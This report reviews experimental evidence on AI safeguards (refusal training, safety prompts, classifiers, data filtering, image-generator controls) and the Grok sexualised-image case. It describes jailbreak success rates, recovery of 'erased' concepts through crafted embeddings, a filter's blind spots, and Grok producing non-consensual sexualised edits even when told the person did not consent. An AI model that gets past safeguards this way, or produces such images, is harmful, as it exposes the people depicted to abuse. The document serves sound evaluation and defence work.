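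Such experiments have tested four safeguards: training the model to refuse or answer safely, safety instructions in the system prompt, classifiers on prompts and outputs, and filtering of training data. The results for all four depend heavily on whether users are trying to defeat the safeguard.

### Ordinary requests and deliberate attacks

An ordinary test sends a model plainly worded requests, some harmful and some harmless. An adversarial test uses requests, often called jailbreaks, that are designed to get past the safeguards.

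Recent models do so well on ordinary tests that their scores barely differ. Anthropic's system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 4.1 (2025) gives a harmless response rate of 98.76% on requests that broke the company's rules, compared with 97.27% for the model's predecessor, Opus 4.

A model can still perform poorly in one category when its overall results are good. *Section 8*, an online summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists an overall harmless response rate of 97.84% and a false refusal rate of 0.06%. But the model failed on more than a quarter of the harmful requests about illegal and controlled substances, compared with less than 5% for Claude Opus 4.6. An Australian provider that checked only the overall rates could have missed a problem with drug-related material, which is part of class 1B.

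Models can do far worse on adversarial tests. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, found that an Anthropic model without classifiers refused only 14% of jailbreak attempts in a test about chemical weapons. That test used a different model and subject from the ordinary tests above, so the scores can't be compared exactly. But the gap is large enough that a provider should not treat a good score on ordinary tests as evidence of resistance to misuse.

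### Training the model to refuse or answer safely

Developers usually teach refusals by training the model on harmful requests paired with refusals. This also tends to make the model refuse harmless requests. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, trace these false refusals to the wording of the training examples, which contain harmless cues alongside harmful ones. For example, if most training examples that mention poison end in a refusal, the model may refuse a gardener who asks which plants are toxic to dogs.

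OpenAI has tried to avoid this all-or-nothing choice by training models to give whatever part of an answer is safe. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward that multiplies helpfulness by safety, each scored from 0 to 1. An answer that clearly breaks the safety policy scores 0 for safety, so its reward is 0 however helpful it is. A bare refusal might score 1 for safety but only 0.2 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.2. A general explanation without the dangerous detail might get a reward of 0.6, so training favours it over the refusal.

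To test the method, the researchers built two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training, with one trained to refuse and the other to give safe partial answers. They sampled about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use and collected four answers to each prompt from each version. An automated grader rated the version that gives partial answers safer on "dual-use" prompts, where the user's intent is unclear, and about equally safe on the rest.

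Human reviewers also compared the two versions' answers to 2,000 of the prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the new version's answers safe, against 87% for the version trained to refuse, and the share they considered clearly unsafe was a third lower. They found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

The gain did not extend to openly malicious requests about illicit behaviour, where the automated grader found slightly more failures with the new method, although Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were less severe. Both versions had safety training, so the experiment compares the two methods but does not measure how much harmful output either one prevents. It is still good evidence for a provider choosing between them, because the new method greatly improved helpfulness without an overall loss of safety.

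Safety training can also improve a model's results on one test and worsen them on another. *PsychoSafe* (2026) describes a model retrained to give psychologically informed refusals. On a benchmark of 440 unsafe instructions, the original model complied with 17.1% and the retrained model with none. But on 200 unsafe prompts that closely resemble harmless ones, the retrained model refused only 17%, compared with 59% before. Some of the answers it gave instead may have been harmless, but a provider that ran only the first benchmark would have missed the drop in refusals.

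Training is expensive, but most of the cost comes before launch. The service does not need a second model to check each request, although a model that reasons about a safety policy before answering uses some extra computing power each time.

### Safety instructions in the system prompt

Once in place, safety instructions only require the model to process some extra text with each request. Their effect is easy to test because the provider can send the same requests to the same model with and without them.

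Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions used on Anthropic's website, claude.ai, than through an API without a system prompt. The improvement appeared in both single requests and longer conversations. Anthropic also reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, and that the website's instructions improved its handling of those requests too.

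Instructions can also compensate for a model update that makes safety worse. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had regressed in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and said that changes to the website's system prompt had largely fixed the problem. A business that uses the models through the API would not get that fix unless it wrote similar instructions itself. These results support Anthropic's argument in the dispute over voting information that it matters how people access a model, though they concern harmful requests rather than questions about deadlines.

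A fall in harmful output does not show that the instructions have made the model any better at recognising harm, because the model may simply be refusing more of everything. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates the two. If *H* is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and *F* the share of harmless ones, its ability to tell them apart is

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

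where *z* converts each share into standard deviations on a bell curve. Its general willingness to refuse is a separate quantity, the criterion:

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

A model with a lower criterion, *c*, refuses more requests, both harmful and harmless. Suppose a model refuses 84% of harmful requests and 16% of harmless ones, so that *d*′ is 2 and *c* is 0. Instructions that only lowered *c* to −1 would make it refuse 98% of harmful requests and 50% of harmless ones. Instructions that only raised *d*′ to 3 would make it refuse 93% of harmful requests and 7% of harmless ones.

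Safety instructions seem mainly to change how willing models are to refuse. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) tested 13 models with eight families of safety prompt, each written at three levels of clarity. The prompts affected this willingness more strongly and consistently than they affected the models' ability to tell safe requests from unsafe ones. Clearer instructions produced more refusals without reliably improving that ability. Some prompts also led models to ask for clarification or offer safe help instead.

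Safety prompts can make a model refuse many harmless requests. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports tests of models that answer questions about pictures, with no safety prompt and with two different ones. The prompts brought limited and inconsistent gains on harmful requests. With one of the prompts, Qwen3-VL refused 43.7% of the harmless requests in one test set. A provider that adds safety instructions before a material change should therefore measure both how often the model complies with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones.

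### Classifiers on prompts and outputs

Among safety features, classifiers have the clearest comparison between results with the feature on and with it off. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic began with a written list of permitted and prohibited topics, which they call a constitution. A language model produced examples of each, and the researchers used these to train one classifier for prompts and another for outputs. The output classifier scores the answer as the model writes it and stops it if the score gets too high.

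With the classifiers on, the system refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, up from 14%. It also used 23.7% more computing, and refusals on real claude.ai traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points. On a service with a million requests a day, that rise would mean 3,800 more refusals a day, most of them probably mistaken.

Anthropic had also invited 405 people to attack an earlier version, with rewards of up to $15,000. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, some extracted harmful information, but nobody obtained answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail of an unrestricted model's answers. That version refused many more legitimate requests than the later one, so a provider should not quote its results against human attackers alongside the later version's low refusal figure as if one product had achieved both.

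Later versions need much less computation. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) added a "probe", a small calculation on numbers the main model has already produced while writing its answer. For a model with 27 billion parameters, a probe needs about 377,000 operations for each word or part of a word. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations, some 20,000 times as many. The probe checks every exchange and sends the most suspicious, about 5.5% of traffic, to a full classifier. The final score combines the two results.

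The researchers compared four designs and counted a serious failure when an attack got substantially detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious failures | Attempts | Failures per million attempts | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and output classifiers (older design) | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
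| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The newer design clearly uses less computing, but it is less certain that it is more robust. At the older design's failure rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four serious failures, and there would still have been about a 12% chance of seeing one or none. The designs also protected different Claude models, and the researchers changed some of the questions and rewards along the way.

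Most of the apparent fall in the refusal rate, from 0.38% in the first paper to 0.05% here, cannot come from the probe, because the older design in this comparison had a rate of only 0.073%. All four systems used classifiers, so the experiment shows which design is better but doesn't measure how much harmful output classifiers prevent.

Weapons of mass destruction are also a narrow subject. Many providers instead use "guard models", ready-made classifiers that cover a wide range of harms. These make many more mistakes in published tests. *TRACE* (2026) compares 18 guard models. One of the best balanced, PolyGuard-8B, missed 9.58% of unsafe prompts and wrongly blocked 9.11% of safe ones.

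Deliberate attacks sharply reduced these guard models' performance. *TRACE* measures performance with the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of harmful items caught and has a maximum of 100%. Against one family of attacks, PolyGuard-8B's F1 score on final answers was 29.89%, and another leading guard model, YuFeng-XGuard-8B, scored 35.16%.

An F1 score can mislead a provider that has little tolerance for false refusals. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) compared guard models after setting each one's threshold to flag no more than 5% of safe items. The developers' own product caught 93.2% of harmful responses, and the next best caught 65.7%. GLM had the second-highest F1 score for responses, 81.3%, but caught only 48.3% of harmful ones under the 5% limit. The ranking needs independent confirmation because the developers have an interest in their own product winning. The method is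 still worth copying because it starts from the rate of false refusals that a service can accept.

Two further experiments tested complete systems with guards switched on. *SaplingGuard* (2026) describes a guard for conversations with adolescents. Researchers added it to nine models without retraining them. The average share of harmful replies fell from 17.1% to 5.3%, and all nine improved.

*Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025) tested an AI system that plans and writes research reports, adding guards one stage at a time. A guard on the user's request raised the share of successful defences from 32.4% to 45.1%. Guards on all the later stages raised it only to 53.7%, so defences still failed in nearly half the cases. False refusals fell from 13.7% to 6.4% with the first guard, although an extra filter would normally add refusals. Presumably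 the guard also changed how the rest of the system treated requests that it had cleared.

*GLiGuard* (2026) describes a guard model with only 0.3 billion parameters that responds up to 16.6 times faster than guards built on ordinary language models. Across nine benchmarks, its average score for detecting harmful prompts was within 1.7 points of the best. Computing cost is therefore a weaker reason than it used to be for a small provider to leave out a guard model.

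### Filtering of training data

Filtering training data aims to stop a model from learning dangerous material. To test this, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text about biological threats. Their filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list. One version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training documents. In another version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents in part of the training data and kept those it judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

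The researchers used multiple-choice biology questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. They first had to fix the test, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. On a harder version in which the models could not compare the options, the filtered models did no better than chance. These models showed no clear loss of knowledge in unrelated subjects.

The effect also lasted through further training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of biology text that the researchers had chosen to restore the missing knowledge. This matters most for open-weight models. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt, for example through a search tool.

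A model that knows less does not necessarily produce less harmful output, and O'Brien and colleagues do not claim that it does. They argue that filtering works against precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not against general tendencies such as writing abusive text or complying with harmful requests. If they are right, filtering should be more effective against detailed instructions for making weapons than against sexual stories about children, which require no specialist knowledge.

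Removing every harmful example may even make a model's general tendencies less safe. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different mixtures of data. One model was trained only on safe text. The others were also trained on examples of refusals and on harmful text rewritten to explain why the content was dangerous. Before any further training, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe under ordinary conditions. The safest started on safe text, with the rewritten material added after 20% or 60% of training.

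Introducing the rewritten material earlier also led to fewer refusals of harmless requests, with no obvious loss of ability. The comparison is between removing harmful text and rewriting it, so it does not show that removal is worse than doing nothing. The models were very small by current standards.

Large developers filter their data, but outsiders can seldom tell how much it helps. O'Brien and colleagues found that several had publicly mentioned filtering, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how they judged its success. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) names some categories of removed content, including sexual content and personal data. The model's developer also used separate safety training, so no one can tell from the finished model's behaviour what the filtering contributed.

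### The trade-off with false refusals

A stricter filter usually blocks more harmless requests too, as filters A and B illustrated, but a safer model need not refuse more. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models on four benchmarks. The table shows results for five of them on a benchmark whose harmless prompts superficially resemble unsafe ones.

| Model | Harmful prompts that produced unsafe output | Harmless prompts refused |
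|---|---|---|
| Falcon-3-7B | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 11.1% |
| Airavata-7B | 11.7% | 40.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 29.7% | 0.3% |

Qwen-2.5-7B did better than Llama-3-8B on both measures, and Airavata-7B did badly on both. Across all 21 models, the correlation between the two rates was −0.032. With so few models, the data would fit any true correlation between about −0.46 and 0.41, so Al Hasan and Biswas are a little too strong in concluding that one rate is essentially no help in predicting the other. The individual results are enough to show that a high refusal rate does not guarantee safety.

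The harmful output figures are also less reliable than the refusal figures, because the two AI models that judged the answers agreed closely on false refusals but much less on which answers were harmful. The averages hide differences between groups. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of the harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people, which blocked people from discussing their own identity. Airavata-7B protected people with mental disabilities poorly, producing harmful output for 9% of hostile prompts about them.

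Developers can sometimes reduce wrongful refusals without making a model answer more malicious queries. Qi, Lyu and colleagues (*Please refuse to answer me!*, 2026) compared a model's likely next words with and without an extremely strict safety prompt, then used the difference to adjust how readily it refused. On five datasets, refusals of harmless queries fell by 10.35% on average, while refusals of malicious ones rose by 0.13%. A provider whose users complain about wrongful refusals should therefore look for a better safeguard before loosening its current one.

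### Other languages and long conversations

Most of these results come from short exchanges in English. The summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card reports minimal differences between Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. That is encouraging for a leading model answering single requests, but all seven languages are widely spoken and have a lot of training text.

Guard models may perform less evenly across languages. *Exstill* (2026), a paper mainly about a processor for language models, includes its developers' comparison of guards on 72,229 items, more than half of them in French, Spanish, Portuguese, German or Chinese. Their larger guard flagged 9.8% of harmless content, while three rivals flagged 17.8% to 29.2%. These figures are averages, and the list omits languages such as Vietnamese and Swahili, so the figures provide little assurance to a provider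 whose users write in those languages.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the many languages of internet text and cultural biases in content moderation make it harder to identify harmful material when filtering training data. A filter that uses a list of English terms would miss most of the same material in other languages.

Longer conversations appear to be riskier. Without a guard, the models in *SaplingGuard* gave harmful replies 9.7% of the time at the first turn, 19.8% at the second and 23.2% at the third. With the guard, the figures were 6.2%, 4.4% and 5.2%. The guard prevented about a third of harmful replies at the first turn and more than three-quarters at the third. Part of the rise without a guard may come from the test, because its conversations were designed to reveal risks gradually. Three turns is also short compared with the conversations of someone who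 uses a companion chatbot every evening.

Long inputs can also weaken refusals, even when the request is openly harmful. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 100 openly harmful requests placed in texts of different lengths. All the models refused every request when there was no surrounding text. At 64,000 tokens, about the length of a short novel, the models still refused 95% of requests on average, but Gemini-3-flash refused only 55%. The models refused much less reliably when the harmful purpose was not stated openly. A provider that supports long documents should therefore test its safeguards at the lengths its users will send.

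### Ranking the evidence

The table ranks the four safeguards by how directly experiments have measured their effect on harmful output. A low-ranked safeguard has weaker evidence but may still be valuable.

| Rank | Safeguard | Main comparison | Effect on harmful output | False refusals | Computing cost | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Classifiers | Sharma and colleagues: one system with and without them | Jailbreak attempts refused rose from 14% to over 95% | Refusals of real traffic up 0.38 points | 23.7% more, and far less in later designs | Narrow subject, tested by the developer |
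| 2 | Training for safe answers | Yuan and colleagues: matched models with different safety training | Human-rated harmful output fell from 13% to 10% | Answers more helpful overall | Mostly before launch | No model without safety training |
| 3 | System prompt | The same models with different instructions | Often falls, mainly through more refusals | Often rise, in one case to 43.7% | Extra text with each request | Effects vary widely between models |
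| 4 | Filtering of training data | O'Brien and colleagues: models trained with and without it | Not measured directly, but dangerous knowledge fell | Not measured directly, but no clear loss of unrelated knowledge | Under 1% of training | Small models, and a test of knowledge instead of behaviour |

Providers need several comparisons that seem never to have been published. One is a test of all four safeguards on the same large model, separately and together, with the same prompts. Without it, a provider cannot tell whether money spent on a better classifier would have reduced harmful output more if spent on training. Another is a test that sorts harmful output by the Australian content classes. Much of the best evidence concerns chemical and biological weapons, and a classifier that does well on those topics may do poorly on extreme violence or pro-terror material.

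No one appears to have tested the effect of the default setting either. All these experiments compare a running safeguard with a different one or none, and nobody in them can change the setting. A supplier of AI models could test this by randomly assigning new business customers a classifier that starts on or off, letting them change the setting, and comparing harmful output and false refusals after several months.

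## Evidence from image and video generators

Image generators need some safeguards that text models do not, and the evidence for those safeguards is weaker. Researchers ran many of the controlled experiments in 2022 and 2023 on now-obsolete versions of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model whose components they could examine separately. Developers of current products seldom publish what each safeguard contributes. The best-documented recent case is the failure of Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which began turning photographs of real people into sexualised images on the social media platform X in late December 2025. X then restricted Grok in stages while journalists and researchers kept testing it.

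### Safeguards specific to images

The earliest safeguard is to keep sexual and abusive pictures out of the training data. A model trained on few pictures of naked bodies should draw them badly even if every later safeguard fails. But filters also remove harmless pictures, some kinds more than others. OpenAI reported in *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) that filtering sexual and violent images from the data for DALL·E 2, an early image generator, made the word "woman" 14% less frequent in the captions and "man" only 6% less frequent. OpenAI corrected for this by giving some of the remaining pictures more weight in training. The strict filter for Stable Diffusion 2.0 also removed many ordinary pictures of people, and Stability AI loosened it in the next version a few weeks later.

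Prompt filters are less useful for image editing than for text, because the harm often depends on the uploaded photograph. "Put her in a bikini" may be harmless for a drawing of an adult, but not for a photograph of a 12-year-old. A filter that checks only the words has to block both requests or allow both. It can also wrongly block a request for nude-coloured lipstick or a diagram of a breast examination.

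Steering works while the model is making the picture. Many image generators use diffusion, in which the model starts with random noise and removes a little of it at each step. At each step it predicts the noise once with the user's prompt (*e*ₚ) and once without it (*e*₀), then exaggerates the difference so that the picture follows the prompt closely. Steering adds a third prediction, based on a description of unsafe content (*e*ᵤ), and pushes the picture away from it. In simplified form, the model uses

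*e* = *e*₀ + *s*(*e*ₚ − *e*₀) − *k*(*e*ᵤ − *e*₀),

where *s* sets how closely the picture follows the prompt and *k* how strongly it avoids unsafe content. If *k* is zero, there is no safeguard. If *k* is very large, the picture may no longer match a lawful request.

Schramowski, Brack and colleagues tested this method in *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023) on 4,703 prompts written by real users. Stable Diffusion produced inappropriate images 39% of the time without steering and 9% of the time with the strongest setting. That is a large reduction for a safeguard that needs no retraining. But these users were not trying to defeat the safeguard, and anyone running the model on their own computer can turn it off by setting *k* to zero.

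Developers can instead try to remove a concept from the model itself, by retraining it until a prompt that mentions nudity, for example, gives roughly the picture it would have given without the word. The change stays in the model when people download it, and there is no setting to turn off. However, in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods for Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024), Pham, Marshall and colleagues tested seven such methods and recovered "erased" concepts in every case without altering the models. They searched for sets of numbers that the model accepts in place of words and that still produced the forbidden pictures. Visitors to a website usually cannot enter such numbers, so this weakness matters most for open-weight models.

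An output check examines the finished picture for a set list of harms, which may be narrower than users assume. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022), Rando, Paleka and colleagues reverse-engineered the filter supplied with Stable Diffusion and found that it checked for sexual content but not for violence or gore. An Australian provider relying on it would have had no protection against most of the extreme violence in class 1A.

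Output checks are harder for video because a clip contains many images. Ten seconds at 24 frames a second is 240 frames. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless frame in a thousand, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag about 21% of harmless clips. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the real figure should be lower, but a provider still cannot check every frame with a threshold that works for single images.

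OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), a safety report on the company's video generator, gives results for a complete set of safeguards. In a test of sexual content using a real person's likeness, the safeguards stopped 98.4% of the unsafe videos and allowed 97.6% of the acceptable ones. Both figures are good, but if many people request unsafe videos, the 1.6% that get through would still be a large number. The test also has no comparison with the safeguards off, so it does not measure how much harmful output they prevented.

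The most direct way to protect people in photographs is to refuse certain edits. A service can block any edit that removes clothing from a real person, or reject uploads that show real people. Such a block depends on recognising real people and defining the forbidden edit well, but not on estimating anyone's age or finding out whether they consented.

### What lawful users lose

Many lawful pictures contain nudity, including life drawings, medical illustrations, breastfeeding guides and photographs of historical art. A classifier that detects bare skin does not detect a picture's purpose, so a strict threshold blocks these pictures along with pornography. A developer can block fewer of them by treating drawings more leniently than photorealistic images, but a medical student may need a photorealistic image.

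Blocking edits of real people has a different drawback, because it also stops people from editing pictures of themselves. A woman who wants to see how a swimsuit would look on her requests the same edit as a stranger who has copied her photograph. The service could ask her to prove that she is the person in the picture, but it would then have to collect a live image of her face. For most services a flat refusal is easier to justify, because she can try on the swimsuit elsewhere, while the victim of a stranger's edit has no comparable alternative.

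Removing a concept can also damage related ones. A model retrained to avoid nudity may get worse at drawing hands, skin or people lying down, because the same parameters contribute to all of them. Average image-quality scores can hide this if most test pictures show landscapes, animals and furniture. A provider should therefore test pictures of clothed people separately, and count wrongful refusals of medical and artistic requests separately rather than combining them into one overall rate.

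### How Grok's image editing began

In late December 2025, X released a feature that let users alter someone else's photograph by typing an instruction to Grok, without asking the person who had posted it. Grok's account then published the result as a reply. *When Grok Becomes A Liability*, a newsletter article, says that X added an "Edit Image" button on 25 December, while The Independent dates the feature to 29 December.

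Demand jumped on 31 December, when Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that. It posted more than 4.4 million, about 14 times as many, in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, according to Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation.

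Grok had some safeguards. *When Grok Becomes A Liability* cites a count by Reuters journalists of 102 attempts within ten minutes to undress people in images. Grok complied fully with 21 and partly with seven, or 27% in total. But *Grok Unleashed Updated*, by the European research organisation AI Forensics, found that simple prompts were enough to get it to comply.

The people at risk had no setting that could protect them. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), AI Forensics' first report on the case, found that nearly all posts in a sample of 50,000 mentioning Grok were replies to other posts. In 97.5% of cases, the person calling on Grok in a reply was not the author of the original post. In one thread, a teenager posted a photograph of herself with a harmless request. Other users then asked Grok to sexualize the photograph, and it did.

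Besides sexual images, Bouchaud found Nazi symbols and propaganda for the terrorist group Islamic State. One user had asked Grok to replace a Nazi flag with an Islamic State flag. Pro-terror material is in class 1A, so a provider assessing this feature in Australia would have had to consider it as well as nudity.

xAI had deliberately marketed Grok as less restricted than its rivals. TechSpot reports that it had introduced a "Spicy Mode" for adult content in August. It also seems to have had few people working on safety. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, when an estimated 83.5 million people a month were using the chatbot by the end of the year. Vergnolle concludes that xAI had removed Grok's guardrails or never built them, for the sake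 of speed, edginess and market value. The documents support the claim that safety had a low priority, but they do not show which safeguards the company considered and rejected.

### How many images were sexualised

Three groups estimated the share of Grok's public images that were sexualised. Their answers differ mainly because they counted different things.

| Who counted | Dates of images | Images examined | What counted | Share |
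|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000 | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% |

Bouchaud used a Google AI model to describe each image and checked 100 by hand. Conger and colleagues used one model to find images of women and another to judge whether those images were sexual, then reviewed a selection. They applied the resulting share to all 4.4 million images and estimated that at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women, a figure they intended to be conservative.

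The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that researches online hate and disinformation, estimated that Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok generated 3 million sexualised images. CCDH found 12,995 sexualised images in a random sample of 20,000 and applied that share to a total of about 4.6 million, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Its definition of sexualised images included those showing people in sexual positions, people in underwear or swimwear, and people covered in fluid intended to look sexual.

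The estimate for children is based on far fewer images. CCDH identified 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, which scales up to about 23,000, with a 95% range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000 from sampling error alone. Errors in judging age could matter more, because a classifier may mistake a young-looking adult for a 17-year-old or the reverse. Among the images in Bouchaud's sample that appeared to show people aged 18 or under, 30 showed girls or young women in minimal attire. AI Forensics did not describe that sample as random.

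None of these figures is a count of non-consensual images. CCDH did not examine the original photographs or the prompts, or determine whether the people shown had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Its total could therefore include pictures that people edited of themselves, and photographs in which the person was already wearing a swimsuit. Vergnolle describes the 23,000 images of children as child sexual abuse material, but CCDH's definition is broader than many legal ones, so some may not meet those legal definitions. Even if only a tenth of the 3 million images were non-consensual, that would be 300,000 in 11 days.

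Under the Australian classes, a sexualised image of a child is class 1A, but a picture of an adult in a bikini may fall in no restricted class, even if the person never agreed to it. Much of the material that caused the public outcry could therefore fall outside what section 24(2) is meant to minimise. A provider that tested only for class 1A and 1B output could pass its own test and still launch a tool that people can use to humiliate women.

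### Each restriction and what tests found

X's first restriction, on 8 or 9 January 2026, limited image generation through Grok's account to paying users. Conger and colleagues reported that the number of images then fell substantially. AI Forensics found that verified users made 22% of the images before the change and nearly all of them afterwards.

This restricted access, but anyone willing to pay could still request the same pictures. Linking requests to a payment may have deterred some people, but the restriction did not make the output safer. AI Forensics objected that X had "monetized the restriction rather than removing the capability".

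On 14 January X said it had taken technical measures to stop Grok's account from editing images of real people "in revealing clothing such as bikinis", as quoted in Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). This restriction applied to everyone, including paying users. A second measure was narrower. Grok would stop users from generating images of real people in revealing clothing only where such images were illegal, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. X did not identify those places.

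The ban on edits largely worked for the requests it described, but users could get much the same result by asking for clothing it didn't list. A week later, Conger and colleagues reported that Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. This weakness is common in safeguards that define harm by a list.

According to Particle.news' *New Tests Find Musk’s Grok Still Generates Non‑Consensual Sexualized Images*, the Indian news site MediaNama found that Grok's account continued to undress women in users' photographs despite the restrictions, and that X applied the restrictions inconsistently across paid accounts.

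X's new limits on the public Grok account did not apply to Grok's own website and app. AI Forensics reported in *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) that the website and app could produce pictures far more explicit than those made on X, including full nudity and sexual acts. On 19 January, it was still finding images and videos of people it suspected were minors, made with Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video tool. PBS reported in *Musk's Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images* that blocking by country had not stopped the standalone app from generating explicit images.

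Nine Reuters journalists carried out the most systematic retest after X had announced the new curbs. Reuters reported in *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) that Grok still produced sexualised images even when the reporters said that the people shown did not consent. According to Particle.news, Grok produced 45 such images from 55 prompts (82%) in the first round and 29 from 43 (67%) in the second. A difference of that size would arise by chance about one time in ten even if Grok had not changed, so the second round is only weak evidence of improvement. Models from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused comparable requests.

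A safeguard usually cannot know whether someone agreed to an edit, but in this test the user had said that the person did not consent. Missing information therefore does not explain the failure. A model trained to treat a lack of consent as a reason to refuse should have refused.

| Restriction | Date in 2026 | What changed | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying users only, for Grok's account on X | 8 or 9 January | Far fewer images, nearly all from verified users | Paying users could make the same edits |
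| No edits of real people in revealing clothing, for Grok's account on X | 14 January | Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis | Leotards and swimsuits, and inconsistent enforcement |
| No generation of such images where they are illegal | 14 January | Depends on the country | Explicit images from the standalone app |

A safeguard added after launch can prevent new images, but by then people have already copied and shared the earlier ones. Bouchaud found in early January that most of the content in the first sample was still on X, although Grok's account had publicly acknowledged the abuse. In June, *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit AI-generated content still on Grok's platform.

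### What a before-and-after comparison can establish

The most useful comparison is from AI Forensics, which found that about half of Grok's images in its first sample showed people in minimal attire. The share had fallen below 10% by 13 and 14 January, which AI Forensics took as a sign that X had introduced some safeguards.

That is probably right, but the announced ban on revealing edits cannot explain the whole fall, because X announced it on the second of those two days. X may have introduced the ban before announcing it, or added other safeguards without saying so. The change in who could use the feature may also have contributed.

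Suppose, for example, that 10% of verified users' images had always been of this kind. These users made 22% of all images before the change, so they would have accounted for only 2.2 percentage points of the original 50%, and the rate among other users would have had to be about 61%. Limiting the feature to verified users would then have cut the overall share from 50% to 10% without any change to the model. Such a large difference between the two groups seems unlikely, but the published figures do not rule it out.

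The paid-only limit affects the total even more. If verified users had kept making images at their old rate and everyone else had stopped, the number of images would have fallen by 78%. The number of sexualised images could then have fallen by a similar amount even if Grok still fulfilled the same share of requests for them.

Demand was also changing. Musk's post attracted people who wanted to try the feature, and their interest might have faded within weeks without any restriction. News coverage could have raised demand by making more people aware of what Grok would do, but also lowered it by making users aware that regulators were watching and that X threatened to suspend accounts. Some of the later requests came from journalists and researchers checking whether the safeguards worked.

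Public data also exclude any abuse that moved elsewhere. A user whose request Grok refused on X could open the app and make a more explicit picture in private, which would lower the count on X but not the total. Nobody outside xAI can measure how often this happened, so the fall on X does not establish how much harmful output the restrictions prevented overall. It does show that some victims benefited, because a public reply beneath a woman's photograph can reach her friends and colleagues at once.

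Repeating the same prompts avoids several of these problems because the requests do not change with demand or publicity. Reuters ran its tests this way only after the January restrictions, so its figures measure the remaining failures but not the improvement. A better test would have sent a fixed set of requests every day, starting before the first restriction, through X, the website and the app, from both paid and unpaid accounts. xAI could make a similar comparison from its own records by counting the undressing requests it received and refused each day.

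Comparisons with rival products are also hard to interpret. The Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a British nonprofit that investigates online abuse, argues in *Grok’d* that basic safeguards can be effective, because ChatGPT and Google's Nano Banana image model have been "far less visibly abused at scale". But those products do not publish each picture beneath the victim's post, so researchers would see less abuse even if there were just as much. The refusals that Reuters obtained from rival models are better evidence because its reporters made comparable requests, but the refusals do not show which safeguards made the difference.

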